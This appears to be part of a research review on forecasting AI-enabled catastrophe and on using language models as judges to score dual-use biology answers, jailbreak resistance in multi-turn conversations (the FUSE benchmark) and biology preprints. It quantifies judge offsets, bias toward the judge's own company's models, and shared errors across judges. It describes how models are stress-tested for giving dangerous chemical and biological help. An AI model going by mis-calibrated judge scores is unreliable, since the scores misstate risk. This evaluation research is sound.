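Researchers can test the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, because many of them are common or can be studied safely. The laboratory trial measured one such step. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters beforehand how different results would change their estimates of the overall risk, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If a repeat trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A repeat would test those predictions within weeks.

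Accurately predicting one step of an attack is only modest evidence that someone can estimate the overall risk. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for the whole group. They had shown that they understood how novices behave in a laboratory, but the overall risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether an outbreak would spread.

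Panels that rate AI tools could use Cooke's method with little extra work. Before rating anything, each expert could give 5%, 50% and 95% values for fifteen or twenty quantities that will be known within months, such as the results of planned tests, the number of downloads of a new biology model or the fraud losses in the next official report. The questions should cover different subjects, so that one wrong belief about the pace of AI doesn't affect every answer. Even if the organisers weighted everyone equally, readers would know how far to trust the panel's ranges.

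Organisers can detect some mistakes without outside data. An expert who puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% a year and at 2% over ten years is being inconsistent, because a steady 1% a year gives a 9.6% risk over a decade. Organisers can also ask the same question again months later, as Wunder and colleagues did with software flaws, to see how much an expert's answers drift when nothing relevant has changed. An expert can pass both checks and still be wrong, but one who fails them can't be relied on to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

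The Delphi panel's estimates are high enough that events by 2030 will partly test them. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, and the other six at least 5%, then on average at least 2.1 of the 24 should do so, provided that nobody takes new measures against them. If none does, that will count against the panel, though not conclusively, because the risks are linked and the panel may have been unlucky. Someone will also have to decide whether AI caused a given loss, which will be much harder for inequality or false information than for a cyber attack. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can score the estimates and use the individual answers to check whether the experts who expected no catastrophe were also right about smaller harms.

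## Language models as raters

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some of the projects described above use a language model for part of the rating. SaferAI used one for eight of its nine attack scenarios, and RAND plans to use one for the first screening of tools in its Observatory. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

Researchers first write a rubric, which describes what earns each score. They give a language model the rubric and an item to rate, and ask for a score in a fixed format. Experts rate a sample of the same items, ideally without seeing the model's scores. If the two sets of ratings agree closely enough, the researchers let the model rate the remaining items.

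In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a model graded 48 answers about biology in 16 seconds for about 16 cents. A research assistant took four hours and cost $240.

### RAND's graders for laboratory instructions

Those 48 answers came from an earlier RAND project. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 language models to write instructions for common laboratory techniques and had an automated grader score the results. Preliminary checks indicated that the grader matched human experts, but the researchers cautioned that they needed a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

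Dev and colleagues' follow-up provides some of that evidence by comparing GPT-4.1 with three biologists with doctorates, who had scored the 48 answers against checklists of up to 22 items. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the biologists' average by a mean of 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for three research assistants without biology training. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage over the assistants was no longer statistically significant.

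This is a good result for such an inexpensive method, but it does not show that the grading model matches experts. Testing that would mean comparing its error with a fourth biologist's. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model, and a grader that can spot what is missing from a poor answer may do worse on a good answer with one subtle mistake.

A judge model's accuracy also depends on its instructions. On a set of replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with a plain rubric and 47% after a program had tried to optimise the prompt.

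### FUSE: the same order, different scores

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison with experts. It tested twelve commercial language models on chemical and biological dangers, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on two scales from 0 to 100.

The defence scale measures how well a model resists pressure to give dangerous help over five rounds of conversation, with higher scores being safer. An empty reply earns nearly full marks, so the score reflects the company's filters as well as the model. The harm scale applies only to replies in which the model complied. It measures how complete, practicable and novel the content is, with higher scores being more dangerous.

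Three specialists in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 conversations and 50 replies without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models.

| | Defence (high is safe) | Harm (high is dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from each expert | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Average score from the judge | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Judge minus expert average | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Rank correlation, judge with expert average | 0.777 | 0.627 |
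| Intraclass correlation among the experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Intraclass correlation, judge with expert average | 0.508 | 0.506 |

The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts but gave them much higher scores. When one rater consistently scores higher than another, the intraclass correlation as Jin and colleagues calculated it falls, but the rank correlation doesn't.

The experts also differed from one another. One scored in steps of five, never used the top of the harm scale and gave lower scores than the other two. Jin and colleagues call this expert stricter, which is true of the low defence scores, but low harm scores are more lenient. Stretching this expert's harm scores to cover the full range cut the judge's offset from 18.4 to 15.4 points, so one person's scoring habits explain only a small part of the offset. On both scales, the judge's average was at least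 14 points above that of the highest-scoring expert.

Because the scales run in opposite directions, the judge's two offsets made the models look better defended than the experts thought, but made their harmful replies look worse.

### An error that grows with severity

The offset also depended on how serious the item was. Jin and colleagues grouped the items by the verdict most of the experts gave.

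| Experts' verdict | Median offset, defence | Median offset, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge's defence scores nearly matched the experts' when a model resisted, but were far too high when it gave in. On the harm scale, the judge scored mild replies too high and the worst ones about right. Both patterns arise because the judge's scores stayed high whatever the experts thought, and so covered a narrower range than the experts' scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models bunched their scores towards the middle of a scale. The bunching on the defence scale is more worrying because the largest errors are in the conversations that went worst.

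Errors in the human scores can produce part of such a pattern. As Sunkavalli (2026) points out in *LLM Judges as Raters*, some items land in the lowest group because the experts happened to score them too low, which makes the judge's scores look too high there. Grouping by the judge's own verdict reverses this effect and should shrink the offset among the unsafe conversations. Yet the offset rose from 17 points on the 31 conversations that the judge labelled safe to 40 on the eight that it labelled unsafe, so the growth of the error on the defence scale seems real. The same check isn't possible for harm because the judge gave no verdicts on it.

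### What an offset does to a threshold

Jin and colleagues use their judge to rank models and advise against reading its scores as absolute risk. A regulator or company might still base a rule on them. The table shows the results of applying two invented rules to the twelve models' published averages, before and after subtracting the judge's average offset.

| Rule | Models caught, judge's scores | Models caught, corrected scores |
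|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model if its defence is below 70 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Restrict a model if its harm is 60 or more | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The models are in the same order in both columns. With the judge's scores, the first rule misses four models it should catch, and the second wrongly restricts every model.

Subtracting a constant is only a rough correction. It lowers the scores of models that defend well by too much, because the judge was nearly right about them. One of the seven models, with an uncorrected defence score of 89.9, may therefore not belong in that group. The correction also does little for individual conversations. For roughly 95% of them, the judge's defence score was between about 28 points below the experts' average and 75 points above it. After the correction, a single score could still be wrong by about 50 points in either direction.

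Sunkavalli measured the effect of a threshold directly, using school essays. Twelve language models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their averages ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from one of the harsher models. Adjusting that model's scores using 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when the human score was a fail, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

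Most of these judges were too harsh, but the judge in FUSE scored too high. In another field, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models rate written assessments of the risks that different types of merchant pose to payment companies. The models scored the assessments 0.46 points higher on a ten-point scale than 26 industry experts did. The size and direction of the offset therefore need to be measured for each task.

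The measurement also goes out of date. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might match the experts better or worse. When Sunkavalli compared two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the newer version's scores for the same essays were 133 points lower and further from the human scores. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study.

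### When even the ranking is unsafe

Using a judge only to rank models works if its offset is about the same for each model, which may not be true in FUSE. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the harmful replies of OpenAI's models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges. For the other companies' models, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points.

A gap of five or six points matters because the harm averages of all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of one another. If the other judges are right and the correction applies evenly, GPT-5.4 drops from fifth most harmful to eighth or ninth. The defence ranking depends much less on the choice of judge. The models' defence scores span 39 points, and their order barely changes when the other judges do the scoring.

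### A thousand biology preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used GPT-4.1 to rate biology preprints. They searched about 52,700 preprints on the server bioRxiv for the names of dangerous agents and related terms, found 2,361 matches and kept the 1,000 most recent. They gave GPT-4.1 only the titles and abstracts. It scored each paper from 0 to 5 on nine criteria for dual-use research of concern, such as whether the work changes which species a pathogen can infect. It also scored three criteria on pandemic pathogens and five on sensitive technical detail. The researchers ran the model three times and flagged papers whose average score was 3 or more on any criterion.

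| Criteria | Papers flagged |
|---|---|
| Nine dual-use criteria | 11.4% |
| Three pandemic criteria | 14.2% |
| Five technical-detail criteria | 5.3% |
| Any of the 17 | 23.2% |

Sharma and colleagues also plotted the share of papers that scored at or above each threshold for each of the nine dual-use criteria. At a threshold of 3, the highest shares were 3.5% for altered host range and 3.1% for changes in the tissues a pathogen infects. The shares fell steeply above 3. A policy with a threshold of 4 would therefore affect far fewer papers than one with a threshold of 3. Sharma and colleagues give no reason to prefer either.

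The scale measures how strong the evidence is that a paper touches on a concern. A 3 means clear indirect evidence or partial direct evidence, and a 5 means explicit evidence. A paper can therefore get a 5 for openly describing modest work on a familiar virus, while more dangerous work described vaguely gets a 2. Sharma and colleagues accept that their scores don't measure capability or intent, but they call papers that score above 3 "high-severity" content.

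No experts rated a large sample of the papers. As a substitute, the researchers had the judge score 500 biology preprints that their keyword search had not selected and 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other subjects. Both groups averaged almost exactly 0. The judge can evidently recognise papers that have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, but this is little evidence that it can tell a 2 from a 3 among papers that do.

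They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the three runs, which tests whether the model's ratings are consistent but not whether they are accurate. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, and only eight reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

A second model, the open-weight GPT-OSS, gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. If that gap is real, the share of papers rated as worrying depends heavily on which model rates them. But the 1.16 is hard to reconcile with the researchers' charts, in which most scores are 0 and few reach 1, so some of the gap may come from how they calculated the averages.

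One specialist could check the scores in about 26 hours by reading the 114 abstracts flagged on the dual-use criteria and 200 others picked at random, spending five minutes on each. Sharma and colleagues plan to compare the scores with expert ratings in future work.

### Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the ratings of three language models in their study of attacks. As with the panel of CVSS experts, averaging reduces individual errors but not shared ones. If five judges each have random errors of about 10 points and all score 20 points too high, their average has a random error of about 4.5 points but is still 20 points too high.

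Language models make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent.

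In FUSE, four of the five alternative judges had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini on defence, slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's 0.777 with the experts. The samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agreement among language models can overstate their agreement with people.

### How much agreement is possible?

Expert disagreement limits how well any judge can do on these tests. The ceiling is somewhat higher than the agreement among human raters, which *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) and Jin and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling. If two equally good experts make independent errors and their scores correlate at 0.64, a judge that made no errors would correlate with each of them at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. On one set of essays, Sunkavalli's best judge correlated with a trained rater at 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated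 with the first at only 0.62.

On the harm scale, the same reasoning puts the ceiling for the average of FUSE's three experts at about 0.97. The judge's 0.627 is so far below that ceiling that disagreement among the experts can't be the main cause of the gap. The test would be much less informative if the experts agreed less. If they correlated with one another at only 0.3, even a perfect judge couldn't get above 0.55 with any one of them, and a mediocre judge could score almost as high.

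### Too few severe cases

The judge in FUSE called only eight of the 50 conversations unsafe. Even if it had matched the experts on all eight, its error rate on such conversations could have been as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 such conversations with no errors. The overall correlation of 0.777 is weak evidence about this error rate because it depends mostly on the other 42 conversations.

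Researchers could ask experts to rate more severe cases and fewer harmless ones, at no extra cost. They shouldn't let the judge pick all of the severe cases, though, because the experts' ratings would then reveal its false alarms but not the severe cases it missed. Testing only the priority tools in RAND's index has the same problem, and so will RAND's Observatory if experts see only the tools that pass the model's first screening.
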